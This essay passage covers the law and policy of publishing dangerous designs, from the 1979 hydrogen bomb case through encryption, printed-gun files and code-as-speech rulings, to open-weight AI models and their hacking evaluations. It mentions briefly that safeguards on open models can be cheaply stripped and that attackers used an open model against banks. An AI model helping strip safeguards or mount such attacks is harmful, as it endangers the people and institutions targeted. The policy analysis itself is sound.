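Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, blocked publication of the hydrogen bomb article on 9 March, at first temporarily. He accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

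General Groves had reasoned similarly about the German bomb. Warren compared the worst outcome on each side and gave little weight to how likely either was. He also needed to consider whether stopping one magazine would keep the information secret, because others could piece together what one freelance writer had. If ten people were trying and each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and publishing within a year, the secret had only a 35 per cent chance of lasting the year.

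The injunction against The Progressive lasted six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had worked out similar information and put it in a letter to a senator. On 16 September a small newspaper in Madison, the Press Connection, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, since the injunction could no longer keep the information secret. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a newspaper report from the time, reports that government lawyers also asked the court to protect papers they had filed in secret, some of which they considered more sensitive than Morland's article.

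The Progressive printed Morland's article unchanged in November. Its editors said he had since learned of some technical errors in it, and that the government's lawsuit had disclosed far more technical information than the article. The lawsuit had also drawn attention to the article and shown readers that officials took it seriously. Independent experts argued that the article contained no secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*.

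Nobody has publicly traced a weapon to the article. This is weak evidence that it did no harm, because a government that had found it useful would be unlikely to say so. Better evidence is that a reader would still have needed a working fission bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, and plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make the fission bomb. India and North Korea have since claimed hydrogen bomb tests, but only after decades of work on reactors, fuel plants and fission bombs. The article could have shortened such a country's design work, much as espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the country would still have needed the plutonium or enriched uranium.

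The appeals court never ruled, so it is still unclear whether the government may suppress a design that a private person worked out from public sources.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, armies and spies were its main users, and the United States put it on the Munitions List. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He released it for free, somebody posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

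Export rules at the time depended heavily on the form in which code left the country. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing printed encryption code was in the public domain, but that a disk with the same code was a munition. Zimmermann's supporters used this distinction in 1997 to ship a later version of PGP to Europe as more than 6,000 printed pages. Volunteers then did the tedious work of scanning the pages back into a computer, so the rule did not keep the program from anyone.

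Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, challenged the rules. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, in June 1992 he submitted an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it to the State Department. The department ruled that Snuffle was a defence article and that he needed a licence to export it. Bernstein sued, arguing that requiring a licence to publish code was a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishments after publication.

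The trial court agreed that Snuffle's source code was speech and struck down the rules. In December 1996, President Clinton moved control of most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein had to challenge the new rules too. An appeals court ruled for him 2–1 on 6 May 1999, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations as* (2003). The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so the ruling, the most famous victory for code as speech, is not binding precedent.

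In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's lawsuit was one reason for the change. There were also commercial reasons: American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that already offered strong encryption, and banks and shops needed it to do business online. Since 2021 people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the encryption is non-standard.

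The old export rules made ordinary users less safe. American companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in about 13 days. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long. Many companies put the weaker encryption into products for foreigners, and some websites still accepted short keys long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick these websites and many browsers into using the short keys, including for visitors in the United States.

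Publishing strong encryption helps defenders for a reason that doesn't apply to most weapons. A good cipher stays secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing the design therefore helps eavesdroppers little, and it lets thousands of specialists look for mistakes before anyone depends on it. Publication also gave criminals and foreign governments strong encryption, and American intelligence agencies lost messages they would otherwise have read. But rival governments had their own mathematicians, so American export controls weakened the protection of foreign customers more reliably than that of foreign armies.

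### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, began posting files for gun parts at the end of 2012. The next year it released files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to take its files down because foreigners could download them, which made posting them an export. It also told Wilson to apply for a ruling on whether ITAR covered them. He applied, and after waiting for a ruling, he sued in 2015.

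The government made a more specific argument about the gun files than it had about encryption. Officials called the files "the functional equivalent of defense articles" because a printer could turn them into a gun almost automatically, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter* (2019). They feared that people would use printed guns in assassinations and that guerrilla groups and embargoed countries would print spare parts. In 2016, an appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached in 3D Gun Printing Case* shows that the court did not decide whether the files were speech.

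In 2018 the Trump administration gave up a case it had been winning and agreed to let the company publish. It offered no findings that the government's earlier fears had been wrong. In later litigation it relied on a Defense Department view that small arms of this kind gave the United States no critical military advantage and were already widely available. That view is hard to dispute as a judgement about rival armies, since no government needs the Liberator, but the states that sued to stop the settlement were worried about murders and plastic guns at airport checkpoints. Export law is mainly meant to keep weapons from foreign powers and armed groups abroad, so it is poorly suited to dangers from individuals at home.

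The states won a temporary order within days and a final ruling in November 2019, but Wilson's company says it had posted the files as soon as it got permission, and the rulings could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), write in their Supreme Court filing, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, that people downloaded its files millions of times after the releases of 2012–2013 and 2018.

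Commerce's rules, rather than ITAR, have covered the files since 26 May 2021, after an appeals court lifted an injunction that had delayed the move. The department still requires a licence before anyone posts online a file that a machine can use directly to make a complete gun, or the frame or receiver, which American law treats as the gun. Its guidance, quoted in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), extends this to design files that software can convert for a machine with "no or minimal additional information". A printed book with the same measurements would fall outside the rule, much as the printed encryption code did in 1994. The distinction between print and files makes more sense for guns than for encryption, because the machine replaces much of a gunsmith's skill.

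New Jersey goes further, and since November 2018 has made it a crime to send anyone in the state, other than a licensed gun manufacturer, a digital model that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or another component. Defense Distributed now screens its customers and refuses unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States. It also sued the state and lost in the Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, on 12 February 2026.

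The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court requested a response, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), and the justices had not announced a decision by early December. The petition also raises a dispute about whether the case belonged in Texas, so the Court could take the case without ruling on code.

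Police figures rarely separate printed guns from other home-made guns, so it is hard to establish how often people use printed ones. The federal firearms bureau (ATF) received 19,273 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2021, up from 1,629 in 2017. Many of these were made from kits of unfinished parts, without a printer. Part of the rise may also reflect police officers learning to report such guns, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect of Wilson's files.

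Individual cases show that the government's fears had some basis. Fighters resisting the 2021 coup in Myanmar printed parts for a carbine called the FGC-9, though they preferred factory-made rifles when they could get them. In December 2024 police arrested a man over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York and said he was carrying a partly 3D-printed pistol. Both weapons were more advanced than the Liberator, which fires one shot and can burst if printed in the wrong plastic.

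The risk added by publishing a gun file varies greatly by country. Many Americans can buy a better gun in a shop than a printed one, so a file mainly helps people who would fail a background check or who want a gun without a serial number. A file adds more risk in Japan or Britain, where a criminal may struggle to get any gun, but that risk is limited because ammunition is also hard to get there.

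### Do American courts treat source code as speech?

In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, which programmers write in a language people can read and software then converts into object code for computers. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

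That protection is limited, because the court allowed the government to regulate what code does if the rule serves an important purpose and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied this test to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech, even as object code, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

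In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) added a threshold test, writing that code with no expressive purpose or use is not covered by the First Amendment at all. She rejected the comparison with music because a score cannot carry out a task merely by having been written. She also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that nobody has a constitutional right to kick someone in the shins, even though doing so is an excellent way to communicate the idea.

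Under her test, a judge considers the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain these things about its files, and the company had turned down a chance to add the details. In *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, the gun-control group Everytown Law interprets the ruling as confirming that states may restrict such files. That goes too far, since a company that described its files properly could still persuade a court that they were speech.

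Blackman and Flores object that the test makes speakers prove their code is expressive before the government has to justify anything. That burden matters most to people without lawyers, who may not publish if they can't predict how a judge will classify their work. Krause would answer that the opposite rule gives the writer of a computer virus a constitutional claim merely for having written code. The Second Circuit's approach suggests that such a claim would usually fail anyway, so in practice the two rules may differ mostly in who has to produce evidence first. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted the test and refused temporary protection to another publisher, again because the complaint gave too few facts.

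In most of the country, a programmer who publishes source code to explain an idea has a good claim to First Amendment protection, much stronger than that of someone who distributes a file only so that a machine will run it.

### What remains unsettled about model weights

No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. Weights resemble object code more than source code, because nobody can learn much directly from reading billions of numbers. No programmer wrote them either, since training produced them. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and sharing them lets others check published results. A court using Krause's test might therefore treat the same file as speech when one laboratory sends it to another, but not when a company offers it as a product. Research papers and training code have a stronger claim to being speech, so a government could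 find it easier to restrict the weights than the explanation of how to make them.

Even if weights are speech, a law could restrict them, as the ban on DVD-unlocking software shows. A government that fears a dangerous model will want to examine it before release, but that would be harder to defend in court. Requiring permission to publish is the kind of prior restraint that American courts distrust most. Warren allowed one only after finding that the article threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The harm from releasing weights would be hard to reverse, but officials might struggle to show that it was direct and immediate, especially if it depended on what an unknown user did a year later.

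The older disputes suggest what evidence would matter. Building a hydrogen bomb from a published design still takes plutonium or enriched uranium, so a government that guards those materials can tolerate a lot of publication. Encryption programs mostly protect the people who use them, and making the programs secret or weak leaves honest users exposed. A person with a gun file needs a printer costing a few hundred dollars, some cheap parts and ammunition, so controlling materials does much less and controlling the file might do more, at least until people have copied it.

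A general-purpose model does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. People might use the same weights to explain nuclear physics to a student, find a flaw in a hospital's software so its staff can repair it, and write a file for a printable gun. The Commerce Department can examine a gun file and decide whether it is ready for a machine to use. To make a similar decision about a model, officials would have to test what it can produce, then modify it as a hostile user would and test it again.

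## Open-weight models from Llama to Kimi K3

No American law required tests of this kind when Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model on 23 July 2024. The model had 405 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and Meta said it matched the best closed models. Critics objected that China would get it too. Two years later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, and Americans were arguing about whether their own companies should use it.

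### Llama and the Chinese military

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the critics in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with the model. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies cannot stop such a theft. Closing them, he argued, would leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best models while universities and small businesses went without. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, so a large thumb drive could hold them. But theft takes time and can fail, whereas publication gives every Chinese laboratory the model on the first day.

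Zuckerberg also pointed out that selling access to models was not Meta's business model. Meta could give one away without losing much revenue, and a free Llama made it harder for OpenAI and others to charge for theirs.

A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered in 2023. The agency judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for later models, so it recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it. By the same standard, Llama added little to what China had, since Alibaba had published its own capable Qwen models that June.

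In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. It also reported that two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer had used Llama 2 to work out jamming strategies for electronic warfare. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban in China.

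The army probably gained little. The researchers trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Meta, called a drop in the ocean. Meta had an obvious interest in playing the story down, but the researchers' base model had only about a thirtieth as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1. The episode is better evidence that a licence cannot stop an army from using a model than that Llama made an army stronger. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama too.

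### DeepSeek R1 and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and its licence let anyone use, change or sell it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips.

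Congress's first concern was the data DeepSeek could collect about Americans. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called the company a "profound threat" and asked for new limits on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The committee also accused DeepSeek of training on data unlawfully obtained from American companies. It warned that DeepSeek's website and app were a channel for gathering Americans' private data, according to CyberScoop. That warning does not apply to people who run the downloaded weights on their own computers, because they send no data to DeepSeek.

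At a House hearing that month, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a speaker argued that if the United States did not set the standards for AI, China would, and that the US government should therefore encourage people to adopt American models. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan took up the idea, saying that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The plan let developers decide whether to release their models openly but promised federal support for openness. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia then put $152 million into open models for science at Ai2, a non-profit institute, a small sum compared with what leading companies spend.

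That summer, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019, while Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Chinese companies kept publishing open-weight models. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, by the following spring their models led the usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

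### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind tests, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 57 on its general index, which placed it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The best earlier open model had scored six points lower.

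Artificial Analysis put K3's cost at 94 cents per test task, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 but about three times as much as the older Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 32 cents. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1.80.

K3 was also weaker at hacking than expected from its general score. The British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it in two ways in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the other test, it tries to break into a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table also includes GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced in August. Its ExploitBench score and those of the American models beside it come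 from Z.ai's own tests, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps reached out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54% | – |
| Best American closed models | 77–78% | 28.5 |

K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But K3 did break all the way through the simulated network, which had no defenders, in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. Ordinary criminals get the American models with safeguards on, so K3 may be more useful to them than its scores in the table suggest.

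Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify holding back its weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company made the model by training GLM-5.2 further. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that open models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

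In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers accounted for 60 per cent of the score, which makes it harder for companies to train their models for the test. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports that the gap between the best Chinese open model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is between Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Moonshot's new K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 but whose weights were not due until 4 November. GLM-5.3, which people could already download, scored 32. The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the gap may have grown partly because the index measures different skills, and not only because companies had prepared their models for the old questions.

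### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Fable 5. He defended ordinary distillation, which companies use to make smaller and cheaper models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration objected to large-scale distillation that used fake accounts or other ways around an American company's terms.

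Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied jokingly that the company must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside researchers who called the accusation political and noted that nobody owns copyright in a model's output.

Xian's dates omit Fable 5's first launch, on 9 June. *Investor and Informant* reports that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend the model on the evening of 12 June, and Anthropic released it to the public again on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have collected answers for a few days in June as well as two weeks in July. It also would not have needed to train the whole model in that time, since a company can spend months training on ordinary data and use a rival's answers only at the end, to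 refine the result. The joke disproves only the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone.

The officials published no evidence that outsiders could check. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for their claim in the hacking tests. The idea is plausible because Fable refuses many requests that look like hacking, so a model trained on its answers would learn less of that skill than of others. But K3 would get the same results if Moonshot had not trained it to hack. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score with a couple of months of extra training, so a Chinese company's priorities can make a large difference to how well its model hacks.

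The House Homeland Security Committee later wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models. This makes the charge against Moonshot more believable but doesn't prove it for K3. If the charge is true, it weakens the case for keeping weights secret, because Moonshot learned from Fable even though Anthropic had never published the model's weights. Anthropic could slow copying by catching fake accounts, but it cannot keep every competitor from getting answers that it sells to the public.

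### What Washington decided

The US government had considered punishing Chinese AI companies before K3 appeared. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved adding these firms to the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence before exporting to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for companies that distilled covertly.

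Putting a company on the Entity List may affect its open models less than Bessent's threat implied. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face's security team downloaded the company's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, and people can download a free model without sending the company anything. To stop Americans from using the models, the government would need a rule that covers their use.

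American companies worried that such a rule might also catch their own open models. On 24 July, dozens of them signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and many more joined over the weekend. The signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them, but argues that a ban is the wrong response. It asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions". It also asks officials to distinguish distillation, which it calls a normal technique, from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. The letter never mentions China, so companies with quite different views on Chinese models could sign it.

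Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Nvidia says the alliance has grown to more than 120 organizations. In March the company had started a separate group, the Nemotron Coalition. Its members, including Mistral, Perplexity and Reflection AI, develop open frontier models together on Nvidia's computers. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

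On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They made twelve recommendations, including that the government build up American open models, require a record of which models a product contains, and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

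These were recommendations, and an ordinary American company could still use a Chinese model in late November. The US government had not restricted American releases in general either. It had targeted chips instead, through the November rule on data centres outside China. Z.ai had been expected to launch GLM-5.5 that month, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that it may not appear until 2027.

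### Whether Beijing will restrict releases

American policy could become irrelevant if China stops publishing open-weight models. The House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. On 17 July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", which some listeners took as a promise to continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the speech also called for security and control, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

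Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban. China already makes people verify their identity to use large online platforms, and running a top model at full capacity can take millions of dollars of equipment. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen is more likely to change officials' minds, though they might respond by requiring safeguards instead of stopping releases. They may also feel they can wait, because if a new danger appears in American models some months before Chinese ones, they can watch what happens and block the Chinese equivalent.

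That reasoning works only for dangers that become known in time. An American company might tell nobody after discovering that its model can do something terrible, or Chinese engineers might find a danger first. A ban would also come too late for any model already published.

Chinese companies could also stop publishing weights for business reasons. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model on its own servers, probably because it is a large cloud company and wanted the customers. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing its best weights but, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. Startups without enough chips to serve many customers have more reason to let others host their models.

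### Does a release arm the rival?

This argument concerns American releases only. When an American company downloads K3, China gains no capability from it, because China already has K3.

How much an American release would help China depends on how good the model is. In late October, publishing an American model that scored 40 on the new index would have given Moonshot, whose own model scored 46, little beyond some ideas. Publishing Opus 5.5, which scored 58, would have given every Chinese laboratory a better model than any it had. It would also have made distillation easier. A laboratory that buys answers sees only the words the model produced, and has to avoid being caught. With the weights, it can also see the probability the model assigned to every other possible word, and can ask as many questions as its chips allow.

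ChatBIT is a poor comparison for that case because it was built on a small, old model. The Nene engine is a closer one, because Britain sold a product that was better than anything the Soviet Union could make. But Soviet factories still had to learn to manufacture the Nene, while a Chinese company could run a published model the same day if it had enough chips. Export controls on chips therefore remain useful even after a release, though they would do more to limit how widely China used the model than to prevent China from studying it.

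### Users and standards

Chinese open models have won users. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1, DeepSeek's first success, for economically valuable work, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

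It is less clear what China gets from these users. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The chairmen's comparison with Huawei, whose network equipment Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove, fits only partly. A telephone company depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, but if Beijing cut Airbnb off, its copy of Qwen would keep working and Airbnb would lose only the next version. The chairmen are right that replacing a heavily customized model can take months, and that a model can end up under a new name in products whose buyers do not know where it came from. A hidden fault in the model is therefore more worrying than a sudden loss of supply.

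Beijing hopes for more than goodwill. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the country's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These could bring in money from future versions, but customers who find the price too high can keep using an old version or switch to another model.

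The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a different benefit, which does not depend on foreign users. China uses its models widely in its own factories and logistics, and the resulting data helps improve the next models. A ban on American use of Qwen would not disrupt this process, since Airbnb's private copy sends no data back to Alibaba.

The argument about users is a modest reason to publish American models. If free Chinese models have given China little control over Airbnb, free American models would probably give America little control over a company in Nairobi. The American models would spare that company some of the risks of a Chinese model, such as political censorship built into its answers, and might lead it to buy American cloud services later.

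### Defenders and attackers

Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* relies heavily on the break-in at Hugging Face, whose security team turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. The team ran it on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, so it did not have to send sensitive logs to another company. The example is persuasive, but OpenAI and Anthropic could meet part of the need by approving trusted defenders in advance. Both already require organizations to register to use their most capable hacking models. Advance approval helps a large company that planned ahead more than a small one that has not registered when it discovers a break-in.

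Attackers can download the same models. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also write that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model. Neither the Hugging Face case nor the Korean one shows whether open models help defenders or attackers more overall, and successful defences rarely make the news.

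Timing is a better basis for policy. AISI, the British institute, estimated that the best open model in June 2026 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models from 2025. During that gap, defenders can use closed models to find flaws that attackers will soon be able to find with open ones. A browser company that sends out updates automatically may need only days to fix those flaws, while a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment may need more than a year. If the gap keeps shrinking by two or three months a year, even fast organizations will have no head start in two or three years.

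This argument does not favour American models over Chinese ones. Hugging Face's defenders managed with a Chinese model, and a criminal could too. An American company would protect nobody by withholding a model no better than GLM-5.3, because attackers can use GLM-5.3 instead. Withholding a much better model would preserve the interval.

### Does restriction leave the field to China?

The House investigation found that the United States lacked an open-weight model competitive at the price and performance customers wanted. American companies had been free to publish one, but they had mostly chosen to sell access instead. Supporters of American open models often say that restricting them would give the market to Chinese companies, but the finding suggests that this had largely happened without any restriction. Promising not to restrict releases therefore does little by itself. Somebody has to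 pay for a good model and then give it away, which is why the chairmen asked President Trump to back low-cost American models, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

A restriction on American use of Chinese models would work differently, by taking away a cheaper option. At the prices Artificial Analysis measured in July, a company would pay about $320,000 a month to run a million tasks with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.8 million with the American model Opus 4.8. Under a restriction, some companies would pay more, some would use a weaker American model, and some would drop the project. The extra security might be worth it for a bank or a power station, but probably not for a company that uses AI to suggest restaurant menus.

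America could win these customers without publishing its best model. In October, an American open model with 48 points would have beaten every Chinese one and still been ten points below Opus 5.5. China would have learned something from it, but much less than from the frontier model. But Moonshot could respond with a model that scores 50, and the Americans with one that scores 52. Six American releases, each two points better than the last, would reach the October frontier, and each could be defended as adding hardly anything to what China had already published.

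The arguments apply differently to the two decisions, and different companies gain from each:

| Argument | An American release | American use of a Chinese model | Who profits if it prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release arms the rival | Against, if the model is better than China's best | Does not apply | Sellers of closed models |
| Release wins users | For, modestly | Against, mainly in sensitive work | American makers of open models |
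| Open models help defenders | For, up to the level already published | For | Chip makers, hosting and security companies |
| Restriction leaves the field to China | For, if somebody pays for the model | Does not apply | Chip makers and startups |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business predicts its position fairly well. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which become less valuable if a free one is nearly as good. DoorDash, which signed the July letter, saves money by using Chinese models. OpenAI signed even though it also sells closed models, but the letter does not oblige any signatory to release a model's weights. This pattern is a reason to check the companies' claims, though some of them are correct. Weights remain available to criminals after a release, as Amodei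 says, and Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, as Nvidia says.

### Buterin on equality of power

In a July 2025 essay on software licences, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, made a case for openness that does not depend on competition between states. He starts with economies of scale. If someone with twice another person's resources makes more than twice the progress, she might have 2.02 times as much the next year, and the gap keeps growing until one actor controls everything. If the ratio grew by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 70 years to go from two to four. If AI raised the rate to 10 per cent, it would take a little over seven years.

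Power concentrates more slowly when ideas spread from the leader to everyone else. Buterin worries that companies can now sell the use of a product while preventing customers from studying or changing it, so the product spreads without the knowledge behind it. He has come to prefer "copyleft" licences, which let people build on shared work only if they share what they build. By this argument, openness could be worthwhile even if it didn't make technology advance faster, or if it slowed the leader, because its purpose is to keep power from concentrating.

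Buterin is also willing to slow AI down. In January 2025 he proposed that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Verdon defends openness and speed, Khosla wanted secrecy and speed, and Leahy wanted secrecy and delay. Buterin can also consistently support both openness and the ability to stop, because who has a technology is a separate question from how quickly it improves.

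Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes nearly the opposite view of equality. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him as saying that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". If nobody can charge for a model, companies may stop paying to develop better ones. That would be a serious problem for someone who wants rapid progress, but much less so for Buterin, who could accept slower progress in return for a more equal world.

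K3 is a harder case for Buterin's argument. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is far too large for a home computer, so its release gave real independence to companies, universities and middling governments, but much less to individuals, who mostly have to rent it from a host. Even so, the people it strengthens far outnumber the owners of a closed model. But equal access to a model that people can use for attacks is only as safe as the ability to defend against them, and Buterin himself wants to put defensive technology first. His argument is therefore strongest for models that help people protect themselves and weakest for a model that lets a small group do irreparable damage.

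## AI models that could produce dangerous designs themselves

When Leahy asked Verdon whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open-sourced, nobody had such an AI. As of late 2026, AI models can write working attacks on some of the most heavily tested software, and two American companies are keeping their models' findings about cryptography secret. Evidence of such abilities is more mixed in biology and still thin for aircraft and engines, so "a model that can design a weapon" could refer to very different capabilities.

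### Engines and airframes

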